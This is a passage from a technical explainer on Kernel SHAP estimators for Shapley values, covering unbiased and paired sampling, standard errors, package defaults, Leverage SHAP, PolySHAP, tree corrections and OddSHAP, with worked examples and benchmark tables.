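### An unbiased version

Covert and Lee found a way to remove the bias. The matrix $A$ depends only on how we draw coalitions, not on the model, so there is no need to estimate it. Its diagonal entries are all 1/2, because a coalition is as likely to come up as the coalition of all the other features. Its off-diagonal entries are all equal to one number, which depends on $d$ and is quick to compute. Their unbiased version uses this exact $A$ and estimates only $b$, with

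$$\bar b = \frac1n\sum_{k=1}^n z_k\,v(S_k) - \frac12 v(\varnothing)\mathbf 1.$$

The estimates are now a linear function of $\bar b$, and $\bar b$ is right on average, so the estimates are too.

Replacing the estimated matrix with the true one usually makes the estimates worse. With three features, the off-diagonal entries of $A$ are 1/6, and the formula simplifies to $\Delta/3$ plus three times the difference between $\bar b_i$ and the average entry of $\bar b$. For the sample {1}, {2} and {1, 3}, the formula gives estimates of 7.33, 1.33 and 3.33.

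Removing the interaction, so that the model is just $4x_1 + 2x_2$, shows what goes wrong. The three sampled coalitions have the same values as before, but $\Delta$ is now 6. The original version returns 4, 2 and 0, which is exactly right. When there are no interactions, a linear model fits every coalition perfectly, so any sample that determines the solution gives the same result. The unbiased version returns 5.33, −0.67 and 1.33. Feature 1 was in two of the three coalitions, more than the expected half, and the exact $A$ cannot correct for that because it describes the average sample instead of this one.

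The unbiased version also has a problem with large baselines. Add 100 to every output of the original three-feature model, which should not change any Shapley value. With the same three coalitions we get:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shapley value | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Original Kernel SHAP | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Unbiased version | 7.33 | 1.33 | 3.33 |
| Unbiased version, 100 added to every output | 74 | −32 | −30 |

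The last row is still unbiased, meaning that these errors average to zero over many samples. The errors come from subtracting half the baseline for each feature, when the features were in two thirds or one third of the sampled coalitions. Subtracting $v(\varnothing)$ from each $v(S_k)$ first, as the original version does, would avoid them without introducing bias.

### Bias and variance in practice

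Covert and Lee compared the two versions on a model that predicts income from census data. They explained one prediction 250 times with each version and measured the error against reference values from a much longer run. The average squared error is the variance of the estimates between runs plus the squared bias, where the bias is the difference between the estimates' average and the true value. Variance made up nearly all the error of both versions, and it was much lower for the original version.

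They then repeated the test on 100 predictions from each of three datasets, with 100 runs of 256 coalitions for each prediction:

| Dataset | Unbiased version: squared bias | Unbiased version: variance | Original: squared bias | Original: variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Census income | 0.0002 | 0.0208 | 0.0000 | 0.0007 |
| Bank marketing | 0.0001 | 0.0125 | 0.0000 | 0.0006 |
| German credit | 0.0026 | 0.2561 | 0.0000 | 0.0002 |

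Only the unbiased version shows a measurable bias, because the number of runs is small. The average of 100 unbiased estimates still has a squared error of about a hundredth of their variance, which is almost exactly what the table shows. For the same reason, the test can't show that the original version has no bias, only that its squared bias is too small to appear in the fourth decimal place.

For the same accuracy, the unbiased version needed between 24 and 36 times as many coalitions as the original on three of four datasets. On the German credit data it needed more than 1,200 times as many, perhaps partly because of sensitivity to the baseline. Covert and Lee recommend the original, although its theory is harder. The unbiased version is mainly useful for analysis, since its variance has a simple formula.

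### Standard errors

Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP returns estimates without indicating how precise they are. Standard errors are easy to get for the unbiased version because the vector $\bar b$ is an average of independent terms. We can estimate its covariance from those terms and convert it into a covariance for the estimated Shapley values.

Covert and Lee give no such formula for the original version, so they use batches. While collecting the $n$ coalitions, they also fit a separate regression to each successive batch of $m$, which takes no extra model evaluations. The spread of the batch estimates gives the standard deviation of an estimate from $m$ coalitions. If the variance is inversely proportional to the number of coalitions, the standard error of the full estimate is this standard deviation times $\sqrt{m/n}$.

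In the three-feature example, estimates from batches of 100 coalitions have a standard deviation of about 0.45. With 2,000 coalitions in total, the standard error is therefore $0.45 \times \sqrt{100/2000} \approx 0.10$. Each batch has to be large enough for its regression to have a solution, and there have to be enough batches to measure the spread of their estimates.

Covert and Lee could only check by experiment that the variance falls in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of sampled coalitions. They found that the variance multiplied by $n$ stayed roughly constant. Mayer and Wüthrich have since proved that for large $n$ the estimates are approximately normal around the Shapley values, with a standard error proportional to $1/\sqrt n$, and they give a formula for the covariance. In a test with four features and 1,000 runs at each sample size, the formula closely matched the actual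 spread with as few as 256 coalitions. The formula involves the true Shapley values, but we can substitute the estimates.

Like the standard deviations that shapr reports, these standard errors cover only the random choice of coalitions.

### When to stop

With a standard error for each feature, we can keep drawing coalitions until the estimates are precise enough. Covert and Lee stop when the largest standard error is below a fraction $t$ of the gap between the largest and smallest estimates:

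$$\max_i \hat\sigma_i < t\,\Big(\max_i\hat\phi_i - \min_i\hat\phi_i\Big).$$

They suggest $t = 0.01$. Using the gap makes the rule independent of the model's output units, so the same $t$ works for a model that predicts probabilities and one that predicts house prices.

Since the standard error is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, we can also forecast when the rule will be satisfied. The Shapley values in the example run from 2 to 6, so with $t = 0.01$ the standard error has to fall to 0.04. After 2,000 coalitions it is 0.10, which is 2.5 times too large, so we need about $2.5^2 \times 2{,}000 = 12{,}500$ coalitions. In 250 runs on the census model, these forecasts were too high at first but became more accurate with more sampling.

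The rule works well for features with large Shapley values but can leave small values uncertain. If the estimates range from −2 to 6, it allows a standard error of 0.08. A feature with an estimate of 0.1 then has a 95% interval from about −0.06 to 0.26, so we don't know its sign. The rule can also fail to stop when all the true Shapley values are equal. The range of the estimates is then due only to noise, and it shrinks at the same rate as the standard errors.

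### Defaults in the Python package

The 12,500 draws in the example would all come from the same six coalitions, which we could have evaluated once each to get the exact answer. With ten features, 39% of draws fall on the 20 coalitions of one or nine features, so these soon start to repeat. (The release notes that ModelOriented, which publishes the R package, wrote for an early version put this share at 75% or more. That is the figure we get by giving each size the weight of one coalition instead of all the coalitions of that size. A later release fixed a bug in the package's kernel weights.)

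The Python package shap, which most people use, reduces this repetition by listing some coalitions instead of sampling them. *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* (2024) describes the procedure. The package first includes all coalitions of sizes 1 and $d-1$, if the budget is large enough. It then does the same for sizes 2 and $d-2$, and so on, until the remaining budget can't cover the next pair of sizes. It uses the rest of the budget for random draws from the remaining sizes. With ten features and a budget of 100 evaluations, the package includes all 20 coalitions of one or nine features. The 80 evaluations left are too few for the 90 coalitions of two or eight features, so it samples from the remaining sizes. The regression has to give the listed coalitions their correct share of the total weight, and the sampled ones share the rest. Musco and Witter note that listing whole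 sizes makes Kernel SHAP substantially more accurate as the budget approaches $2^d$.

The default budget is $2d + 2048$ coalitions. The SHAP documentation describes this setting as the number of times to re-evaluate the model, but it counts coalitions, as the software company Seldon says in the documentation for its own version, *KernelSHAP*. The default covers every coalition for up to 11 features. With 30 features, it covers 2,108 of more than a billion.

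The number of sampled coalitions is fixed in advance, so easy and hard predictions get the same number. The package returns no standard errors, but a user can check how precise the values are by running the explanation several times with different random seeds and comparing the results.

### Feature selection by default

If a model has more than ten features, the package's default setting, "num_features(10)", keeps ten and gives the rest a SHAP value of exactly zero. Like LIME, the package first selects features with a lasso (a regression with an L1 penalty), then refits without the penalty using only those features.

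The values still add up to the prediction minus the baseline, so the ten remaining features receive the credit of the others. Suppose a model adds up 30 independent features, and each contributes 1 to a prediction that is 30 above the baseline, so the correct SHAP values are all 1. With the default setting, twenty features get 0 and the other ten average 3. The features are interchangeable, but their values are very different, and sampling more coalitions would not help. With 11 features, the budget covers all 2,046 coalitions that the regression needs, but the selection step still removes one feature.

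This default was introduced in version 0.47.0, released in March 2025 according to SHAP's *Release notes*. The earlier default, "auto", selected features only if the budget covered less than 20% of the possible coalitions, which with the default budget meant when there were 14 or more features. It used the Akaike information criterion to choose how many to keep. The same code can therefore give noticeably different explanations before and after an upgrade.

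Selecting features makes sense when only a few matter, because a regression with fewer coefficients has less variance and a short explanation is easier to read. But someone who wants estimates of all the Shapley values can turn selection off by setting the parameter `l1_reg` to 0. A zero in the default output may only mean that the feature was not among the top ten.

### Summarising the background data

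The package uses all the background rows it receives, but prints a warning if there are many. An example in InterpretML's *Shapley Additive Explanations* passes the 455 training rows of a breast cancer dataset with 30 features. At the default budget, each explanation would take 959,140 model evaluations. The warning suggests reducing the rows to $K$ with `shap.sample`, which picks rows at random, or `shap.kmeans`, which groups the rows into $K$ clusters and uses the cluster centres. These centres may not resemble any real row. With $K = 50$, the number of evaluations falls to 105,400.

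### Iterating to a target precision in R

The R package kernelshap combines listing coalitions with Covert and Lee's stopping rule. For up to eight features, it evaluates every coalition. For nine to 16 features, it lists all coalitions of one, two, $d-2$ or $d-1$ features. For more than 16, it lists only those of one or $d-1$ features. It then samples in rounds of $2d$ coalitions, drawn in pairs of a coalition and its complement. Each round also includes the listed coalitions, which are evaluated only once. Sampling stops after the first round in which the largest standard error is below 0.005 times the gap between the largest and smallest SHAP values, or after 100 rounds.

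| | shap (Python) | kernelshap (R) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluates every coalition | up to 11 features | up to 8 features |
| Budget with more features | $2d + 2048$ | until precise enough, at most 100 rounds of $2d$ plus the listed coalitions |
| Features kept | 10 | all |
| Background data | chosen by the user | 200 random rows if the user supplies none |
| Precision reported | none | standard errors and whether the target was met |

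With 30 features, the R package may use between a few hundred and 6,060 coalitions, depending on how hard the prediction is to explain. With 200 background rows, that means up to 1,212,000 model evaluations per explanation. The package returns a full set of values even when it reaches the limit of 100 rounds without converging, so users should check the reported convergence.

The R package shapr has a similar rule, but its *general usage* guide gives a default tolerance of 0.02, four times kernelshap's 0.005. By the square-root rule, shapr therefore needs only about a sixteenth as many sampled coalitions for the same prediction and sampling method.

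## Changes to Kernel SHAP that reduce its error

If a model has no interactions, Kernel SHAP is exact as soon as the sampled coalitions determine a solution. Its error therefore comes from interactions that the linear regression can't fit, and from drawing only some of the coalitions. For a fixed budget, we can reduce the error by choosing the coalitions better or by fitting something more flexible than a linear model. The simplest change, paired sampling, does some of both.

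### Paired sampling

Covert and Lee proposed evaluating, with each sampled coalition $S$, the coalition $\bar S$ of all the other features. The coefficients have to add up to $\Delta = v(D) - v(\varnothing)$, so both evaluations tell us about the same quantity, the total credit of the features in $S$. One estimate of it is $v(S) - v(\varnothing)$, which is what these features add if they come first. The other is $v(D) - v(\bar S)$, which is what they add if they come last. The regression gives both the same weight, so a pair has the same effect as a single data point with the average value

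$$\tfrac12\big[v(S) - v(\varnothing) + v(D) - v(\bar S)\big].$$

Take the model $f(x) = 4x_1 + 2x_2 + 6x_1x_3$, with the explained instance $(1,1,1)$ and a background row of zeros. Features 1 and 3 share the interaction equally, so the Shapley values are 7, 2 and 3. Suppose we draw {1} and {2} and add their complements:

| Pair | Added if first | Added if last | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
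| {1} and {2, 3} | 4 | 12 − 2 = 10 | 7 |
| {2} and {1, 3} | 2 | 12 − 10 = 2 | 2 |

The constraint leaves a value of 3 for feature 3, so all three estimates are exact. Four coalitions sampled without pairing can give much less accurate estimates. For example, {1}, {2}, {3} and {1, 2} give 5.2, 3.2 and 3.6.

Pairing doesn't do this for three-way interactions. With the earlier model $f(x) = 4x_1 + 2x_2 + 6x_1x_2x_3$, the same two pairs give 7, 5 and 0 instead of the correct 6, 4 and 2. Feature 1 gets none of the interaction if it comes first and all 6 if it comes last, so its average share is 3 instead of 2. Feature 2 also gets 3, which leaves nothing for feature 3 because the three values must add up to 12. Adding the remaining pair, {3} and {1, 2}, gives averages of 7, 5 and 3. These add up to 15 instead of 12, so the regression subtracts 1 from each and gets the correct values.

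### When pairing lowers the variance

Covert and Lee proved a theorem about the effect of pairing on the variance, but only for the unbiased version of Kernel SHAP. They compare $2n$ independent coalitions with $n$ pairs, so the number of evaluations is the same. If $z$ is the vector of zeros and ones for a random coalition $S$, the difference between the two covariance matrices is

$$\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{independent}} - \mathrm{Cov}_{\text{paired}} = \frac{1}{2n}\,C\,G\,C^\top, \qquad G = -\mathrm{Cov}\big(z\,v(S),\ (\mathbf 1 - z)\,v(\bar S)\big).$$

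The matrix $C$ depends only on the number of features. By the theorem, if $G$ is positive semidefinite, meaning that $a^\top G a \ge 0$ for every vector $a$, then pairing can't increase the variance of any estimated Shapley value.

This condition doesn't hold for every model. Covert and Lee could prove only that the diagonal entries of $G$ are never negative. They conclude from this that pairing lowers the variance of each Shapley value estimate, but that doesn't follow. Each estimate combines all the entries of the vector $\bar b$, so its variance also depends on the off-diagonal entries of $G$.

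The model that returns 1 if at least two of three yes/no features are 1 is a counterexample once we subtract 1/2 from its output. Every coalition then has a value of 1/2 or −1/2, and its complement has the opposite value. In the unbiased version, a pair gives exactly the same estimate as one coalition alone, so for a given number of evaluations, pairing doubles the variance. Pairing doesn't help the original version either, because any group of features adds the same amount whether it comes first or last. (Reversed feature orders failed on this model for the same reason.)

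Mayer and Wüthrich proved that pairing each coalition with its complement never increases the large-sample variance of the original version of Kernel SHAP. But they compare $n$ pairs with $n$ single coalitions, so the paired version uses twice as many evaluations. Their result therefore doesn't show that evaluating the complement reduces the variance more than evaluating another random coalition would.

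In practice, pairing usually reduces the error. In Covert and Lee's experiments, the original estimator needed about nine times as many samples on average to reach the same accuracy without pairing as with it. The ratio was 12.7 on census data, 7.4 on bank marketing data, 13.7 on German credit data and 2.5 on breast cancer gene data. For the unbiased version, pairing reduced the number of samples needed by a factor of two to three on three of these datasets and by a factor of 41 on the German credit data. That large gain may come from the unbiased version's sensitivity to the baseline. With pairing, every feature is in exactly half the coalitions, so the errors from a large baseline cancel.

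### Odd and even parts

*An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* gives a general explanation of why pairing works. It splits the value function into two parts:

$$v_{\text{odd}}(S) = \frac{v(S) - v(\bar S)}{2}, \qquad v_{\text{even}}(S) = \frac{v(S) + v(\bar S)}{2}.$$

If we swap a coalition for its complement, the odd part of $v$ changes sign and the even part stays the same. Only the odd part affects the Shapley values. Suppose a coalition $S$ of $s$ features includes feature $i$. In the formula for $\phi_i$, the coefficient of $v(S)$ is $(s-1)!\,(d-s)!/d!$. The complement has $d-s$ features and doesn't include $i$, so its value has the same coefficient with a minus sign. So $\phi_i$ depends only on the differences $v(S) - v(\bar S)$, in which the even part cancels.

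Without pairing, the even part acts as noise, because it affects the value of every coalition we draw and the linear model can't fit it. It cancels exactly only if each coalition's complement is also in the sample. When we sample coalitions in complementary pairs, the total squared error separates into a sum for the odd part and a sum for the even part, and the even part no longer influences the estimates.

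This also explains why two-way interactions do no harm. If $z_i$ is 1 when feature $i$ is known and 0 otherwise, the odd part of the product $z_iz_j$ is

$$\frac{z_iz_j - (1-z_i)(1-z_j)}{2} = \frac{z_i + z_j - 1}{2}.$$

This is linear, so a linear model can fit it perfectly. The odd part of a product of three features isn't linear, which is why the second example went wrong.

The result holds even for models that also have larger interactions. In *PolySHAP*, Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026) proved that paired Kernel SHAP gives exactly the same estimates as a regression on the same pairs that also includes every two-way product, as long as both regressions have a unique solution. With 30 features, the larger regression has 465 coefficients and paired Kernel SHAP has 30. Paired Kernel SHAP can give an answer from 29 suitable pairs.

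In experiments by Fumagalli and colleagues, a regression with all products of up to three features also gave the same estimates under pairing as one with all products of up to four. They conjectured a general rule, which *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* proved. Under pairing, if a regression includes all products of up to some odd number of features, adding all products with one more feature doesn't change the estimated Shapley values.

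Mayer and Wüthrich had already proved in 2025 that paired Kernel SHAP is exact when there are only two-way interactions. In that case, any $d-1$ linearly independent coalitions and their complements are enough, so we don't need to choose them at random. If two such sets produce different estimates, there must be an interaction among three or more features.

One interaction of this kind can affect the estimates for features not involved in it. Mayer and Wüthrich tried a five-feature example in which the first two features interacted only with each other, while the other three had more complicated interactions. Paired Kernel SHAP with 100 random pairs estimated the first Shapley value as −0.859 instead of the correct −0.815. One feature order and its reverse gave the exact values for the first two features, although the other three were still wrong.

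With pairing, 1,000 coalitions give only 500 separate data points, so independent coalitions may work better if the even part is small. However, *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* compared the two with 10,000 coalitions and found that pairing was better for every model tested.

### Leverage scores

Kernel SHAP draws coalitions in proportion to their weights in the regression. This choice is reasonable but, as Musco and Witter point out, only a heuristic. Their method, Leverage SHAP, instead draws coalitions using leverage scores, a standard tool for solving large regressions from a sample of the data.

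The leverage score of a data point is the amount by which the fitted value at that point changes when its observed value rises by one unit. A point with a score of 1 completely determines its own fitted value, and a point with a score near 0 hardly affects it. If $x_k$ is row $k$ of the regression's data matrix $X$, written as a column, then

$$\ell_k = x_k^\top (X^\top X)^{+} x_k,$$

where $^+$ denotes the pseudoinverse, a version of the inverse that also exists for singular matrices.

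We can't calculate these scores one by one for $2^d$ coalitions, but symmetry gives a simple formula. The proof that the regression returns the Shapley values used centred variables $c_i(S)$. Their squares add up to $s(d-s)/d$ for a coalition of size $s$, and the normal matrix just multiplies vectors whose entries sum to zero by $(d-1)/d$. The leverage score of $S$ is therefore

$$\ell(S) = \mu(s)\cdot\frac{s(d-s)}{d}\cdot\frac{d}{d-1} = \frac{1}{\binom{d}{s}}.$$

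There are $\binom{d}{s}$ coalitions of size $s$, so the scores for each size add up to 1. To sample by leverage, we draw a size from 1 to $d-1$, with all sizes equally likely, and then pick that many features at random.

With 30 features, leverage sampling draws each coalition size 3.4% of the time, while Kernel SHAP draws a single feature 13.1% of the time and a coalition of 15 features only 1.7%. Because leverage sampling doesn't match the Shapley kernel, the regression must correct for this by weighting each sampled coalition in proportion to $1/(s(d-s))$.

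Leverage SHAP also uses pairs and never evaluates the same coalition twice. It includes each pair with probability $\min(1, 2c/\binom{d}{s})$, where the constant $c$ sets the expected number of evaluations. If a size has few enough coalitions, this probability reaches 1 and Leverage SHAP includes them all. With 30 features and a budget of 1,502 evaluations, it uses two on the empty and full coalitions, then includes all 60 coalitions of 1 or 29 features and about 53 of each size in between.

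### What the guarantee says

Let $F$ be the regression's weighted squared error over all the coalitions, including those we didn't draw. The exact Shapley values $\phi$ minimise $F$. Musco and Witter prove that the estimates $\hat\phi$ satisfy

$$F(\hat\phi) \le (1+\varepsilon)\,F(\phi)$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, if the number of evaluations is of order $d\log(d/\delta) + d/(\varepsilon\delta)$. For a fixed accuracy and failure probability, this is of order $d \log d$, compared with $2^d$ for the exact calculation. Reducing the failure probability from 10% to 1% makes the second term ten times as large, and so does having ten times as many features.

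The theorem bounds how well the estimates solve the regression, which isn't what a user wants to know. In many regressions, very different coefficients can fit almost equally well. That can't happen here, because the normal matrix treats all directions alike. Moving away from the Shapley values increases the objective by

$$F(\hat\phi) - F(\phi) = \frac{d-1}{d}\sum_i (\hat\phi_i - \phi_i)^2.$$

The sum of the squared errors is therefore at most $\frac{d}{d-1}\,\varepsilon F(\phi)$. In the example with the three-way interaction, $F(\phi)$ is 20, so the bound is $30\varepsilon$. Setting $\varepsilon = 0.01$ guarantees a sum of at most 0.3.

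Musco and Witter write this bound as $\varepsilon\gamma\sum_i\phi_i^2$, where $\gamma$ compares the part of the value function that the linear model can't fit with the part it can. Without interactions, $\gamma$ is zero and the estimates are exact. Musco and Witter measured $\gamma$ for boosted tree models on four datasets with 4 to 12 features, and the medians ranged from 0.14 to 0.40. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and $\gamma$ is 0.4, the squared errors add up to at most 4% of the sum of the squared Shapley values.

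The bound applies to all the features together, so the estimate for a feature with a small Shapley value can still have the wrong sign. Musco and Witter explain that no fast method could guarantee an estimate of every Shapley value to within a constant factor. If $v$ is zero for every coalition except perhaps one, we may have to check all $2^d$ coalitions to tell whether the Shapley values are zero.

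The bound can also overstate the error, because $F(\phi)$ includes the even part of the value function. For $4x_1 + 2x_2 + 6x_1x_3$, the bound is $18\varepsilon$, but paired sampling has no error. The theorem also gives the number of evaluations only up to a constant factor, so we still need standard errors to decide how many to use.

When Musco and Witter first submitted their paper, nobody had proved a guarantee of this kind for Kernel SHAP. They report that Tyler Chen and others have since done so, in a 2025 paper whose framework covers both methods. Liu and colleagues instead studied the usual large-sample formula for the mean squared error of weighted-average and regression estimators. The formula is accurate once the number of sampled coalitions is of order $d$ times a power of $\log d$, far below $2^d$.

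### How much Leverage SHAP helps

Musco and Witter tested Leverage SHAP on boosted tree models for eight datasets, because there is a fast exact method for trees. They compared it with Kernel SHAP in the SHAP package, which also uses pairs and lists whole sizes when the budget allows. The budgets ranged from $5d$ to $160d$ coalitions, with 100 runs for each. This table gives Leverage SHAP's mean squared error as a fraction of the package's:

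| Dataset | $5d$ | $20d$ | $160d$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California housing | 0.09 | 0.05 | exact |
| Diabetes | 0.18 | 0.26 | exact |
| Adult (census) | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Correlated (synthetic) | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Independent (synthetic) | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| NHANES (health survey) | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Communities (crime) | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

The eighth dataset, Iris, has only four features, so both methods were exact at every budget.

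The ratio averages 0.50 over all the datasets and budgets where the methods weren't exact, so Musco and Witter report a 50% reduction in error. The average reduction is 75% on the three datasets with 8 to 12 features, where we could often evaluate every coalition anyway, and about 35% on the four larger ones. These are squared errors, so on the larger datasets the typical error in a SHAP value falls by only about 20%.

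Musco and Witter also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. With a budget of $10d$, the squared errors, relative to the sum of the squared Shapley values, were:

| Method | Adult | Communities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kernel SHAP, no pairing | 0.060 | 0.118 |
| Kernel SHAP, paired | 0.0064 | 0.026 |
| Leverage SHAP, no pairing | 0.043 | 0.067 |
| Leverage SHAP, paired, repeats allowed | 0.0047 | 0.014 |
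| Leverage SHAP | 0.0042 | 0.014 |

Pairing makes by far the largest difference. Leverage sampling without pairing is much less accurate than ordinary Kernel SHAP with pairing. Avoiding repeated coalitions matters mainly when the budget is a large fraction of $2^d$. Adding a lot of random noise to the coalition values removed most of Leverage SHAP's advantage, and the package's version of Kernel SHAP then did slightly better on some datasets.

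### Adding products of features

After pairing, the remaining error comes from interactions among three or more features. PolySHAP deals with these by adding products to the regression:

$$g(S) = v(\varnothing) + \sum_{i\in S}\phi_i + \sum_{T\in\mathcal I,\ T\subseteq S}\phi_T.$$

Here $\mathcal I$ is a list of feature sets that we choose in advance, and $\phi_T$ is the coefficient for the product of the features in $T$. The coefficients must add up to $\Delta$. As before, we get the Shapley values by splitting each product's coefficient equally among its features.

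In an earlier section, we fitted Kernel SHAP to the coalitions {1}, {2} and {1, 3} for the model $4x_1 + 2x_2 + 6x_1x_2x_3$ and got estimates of 4, 5 and 3. If we add the product of all three features to that regression, the three coalitions give coefficients of 4, 2 and 0 for the single features, and the constraint gives the remaining 6 to the product. Splitting that 6 equally among the three features gives the correct values of 6, 4 and 2.

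Fumagalli and colleagues prove that, whichever products we choose, PolySHAP's estimates converge to the Shapley values as the sample grows to include every coalition. A poor choice only adds coefficients to estimate, which increases the error for small samples.

A regression that includes all products of two or three features has 4,525 coefficients for 30 features and 171,801 for 101. It needs at least about as many coalitions as coefficients, and the time to solve it grows with the square of the number of coefficients.

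Fumagalli and colleagues tested PolySHAP on 15 tabular, image, language and synthetic problems with 8 to 101 features, using up to 20,000 coalitions. Without pairing, adding any number of products reduced the error. With pairing, two-way products made no difference, as the theorem predicts, and only three-way products reduced the error. Including all the three-way products gave the best results on five of the tabular datasets, which had 8 to 30 features. With 60 or more features, the researchers could include only a small selection of three-way products, and the improvement was modest.

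### Fitting trees and correcting them

A boosted tree ensemble can learn important interactions without being told which ones to include. We train it on the sampled coalitions, encoding each coalition $S$ as $d$ zeros and ones and using $v(S)$ as the outcome. It then predicts the value of any coalition without running the original model.

We can calculate the Shapley values of such an ensemble exactly, one leaf at a time. Suppose a leaf adds $a$ to the prediction when a coalition reaches it, which happens if the coalition contains all of $r$ required features and none of $l$ excluded features. In a random order, a required feature contributes $a$ if it comes after the other required features and before all the excluded ones, which has probability $(r-1)!\,l!/(r+l)!$. An excluded feature contributes $-a$ if it comes after all the required features and before the other excluded ones, which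 has probability $r!\,(l-1)!/(r+l)!$. For example, if a leaf adds 12 and requires features 1 and 2 but excludes feature 3, the features get 2, 2 and −4. Adding each feature's amounts over all the leaves gives its Shapley value for the ensemble.

These are the Shapley values of the trees, though, and the trees may never match $v$ exactly. The estimates are therefore not consistent in general. Witter, Liu and Musco added a correction in 2025, in a method called RegressionMSR. If $h(S)$ is the trees' prediction, the corrected estimate is

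$$\hat\phi_i = \phi_i(h) + \frac1m\sum_{t=1}^m w_i(S_t)\big[v(S_t) - h(S_t)\big].$$

The sum estimates the Shapley value of $v(S) - h(S)$, the part of $v(S)$ that the trees fail to predict. If we draw coalition sizes from 0 to $d$ with equal probability, the weight $w_i(S)$ is $(d+1)/s$ when $S$ contains feature $i$ and $-(d+1)/(d-s)$ when it doesn't. Liu and colleagues show that with $h = 0$, this kind of estimator is the unbiased version of Kernel SHAP. With the trees, the estimator's error depends on the size of $v(S) - h(S)$ instead of $v(S)$, so its variance is low if the trees predict well.

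RegressionMSR uses the same coalitions to train the trees and to correct them. If the trees fit those coalitions almost exactly, the differences $v(S_t) - h(S_t)$ are all close to zero and the correction does almost nothing, even if the trees are inaccurate on other coalitions. Liu and colleagues avoid this in their estimator by correcting each fitted model with coalitions that it wasn't trained on. But Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) found in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* that reusing the coalitions made their estimates substantially more accurate, probably because splitting a small sample leaves too little data for each step.

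Thies and colleagues extend the method to interactions between features and call the result ProxySHAP. For ordinary Shapley values, their bound on the correction's variance grows only with $\log d$, and the correction reliably helped in their tests. For interactions among $k$ features, the bound grows with $d^{k-1}$, and the correction can make the estimates worse. They recommend it mainly for problems with fewer than 30 features. Tuning the trees' settings also reduced the error considerably, but took a lot of extra computing time.

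### Fitting only the odd part

*An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* combines trees with a regression in a method called OddSHAP. The regression doesn't use ordinary products, because they mix odd and even parts. It uses Fourier terms, defined for each set of features $T$ as

$$\chi_T(S) = (-1)^{|S\cap T|}.$$

$\chi_T(S)$ is 1 if $S$ contains an even number of the features in $T$, and −1 otherwise. $\chi_T$ is an odd function if $T$ has an odd number of features, and an even function otherwise. We can therefore leave out every term with an even number of features.

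OddSHAP first draws pairs of coalitions and trains boosted trees on them. It then finds the odd Fourier terms with the largest coefficients in the trees, and fits a regression to the coalition values using only those terms and the single features. By default it uses one coefficient for every ten coalitions. If $\beta_T$ is the fitted coefficient of $\chi_T$, the Shapley value is

$$\phi_i = -2\sum_{T\ni i,\ |T|\text{ odd}}\frac{\beta_T}{|T|}.$$

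For the product of three features, the coefficient is −1/8 for each single feature and −1/8 for all three together. Each feature gets $2(1/8 + 1/24) = 1/3$, which is the correct value.

OddSHAP uses the trees only to choose which terms to include, so a bad choice doesn't make the estimates inconsistent. The exception is when the budget is below $10d$, which is too small for the regression, and OddSHAP returns the trees' Shapley values uncorrected.

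### The richer fits compared

*An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* also compares all these methods on the same eight problems, with about $100d$ coalitions each and pairing throughout. This table shows their mean squared errors as multiples of Leverage SHAP's:

| Problem | Features | PolySHAP, three-way | Trees alone | Trees with correction | OddSHAP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film reviews (language model) | 14 | 1.04 | 4.7 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
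| Real estate | 15 | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.002 |
| Images (vision transformer) | 16 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 1.3 | 13 | 9.4 | 0.13 |
| Independent (synthetic) | 60 | – | 1.9 | 0.37 | 0.06 |
| Correlated (synthetic) | 60 | – | 12 | 3.0 | 0.25 |
| NHANES | 79 | – | 1.1 | 0.39 | 0.09 |
| Communities | 101 | – | 7.1 | 0.75 | 0.17 |

PolySHAP reduced the error about a thousandfold on the real estate data but didn't help on the other three problems where it ran. Trees alone were worse than Leverage SHAP on seven of the eight problems. Adding the correction always reduced their error, but on the breast cancer data it was still more than nine times that of Leverage SHAP.

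OddSHAP was the only one of these methods to beat Leverage SHAP on every problem, but trees with the correction did better than OddSHAP on the two neural networks. The other six models are boosted trees, which may favour methods that use trees to approximate $v$ or to find its interactions.

Assuming that a model has no interactions among many features can reduce error even further when the assumption is true. The same comparison included a method by Zhou and others that uses a fixed set of coalitions and ignores interactions among five or more features. Its error was about a seventh of OddSHAP's on the breast cancer model, but 35 times OddSHAP's on the language model.

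OddSHAP can also include too many terms. With 10,000 coalitions and about 1,000 terms, its error was at least 6 times smaller than Leverage SHAP's on the problems shown, and 62 times smaller on the breast cancer data. With many more terms, the regression began to overfit and the error rose again.

These comparisons consider only the number of coalitions evaluated, but fitting the richer models also takes time. OddSHAP's number of terms grows with the budget, so doubling the budget makes its regression take about eight times as long. In a test where each coalition took a millisecond to evaluate, the methods ranked similarly by total running time. If the model being explained is much faster than that, drawing more coalitions and keeping the linear regression may be quicker.

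## How accurate the estimates are in practice

A SHAP value from standard software can be wrong for four separate reasons. Evaluating more coalitions reliably fixes only one of them.

### Four sources of error

Suppose we want the conditional SHAP value $\phi_i$, but we run Kernel SHAP with $K$ background rows, a sample of coalitions and the Python package's default feature selection. The error of the estimate $\hat\phi_i$ is then a sum of four parts:

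$$\hat\phi_i - \phi_i = \underbrace{\big(\hat\phi_i - \phi_i^{\text{sel}}\big)}_{\text{coalitions}} + \underbrace{\big(\phi_i^{\text{sel}} - \phi_i^{K}\big)}_{\text{selection}} + \underbrace{\big(\phi_i^{K} - \phi_i^{\text{marg}}\big)}_{\text{background}} + \underbrace{\big(\phi_i^{\text{marg}} - \phi_i\big)}_{\text{value function}}$$

Here $\phi_i^{\text{marg}}$ is the marginal Shapley value for the whole population, $\phi_i^K$ is the same value computed with only $K$ background rows, and $\phi_i^{\text{sel}}$ is the value the regression would return if it used every coalition but kept only the selected features.

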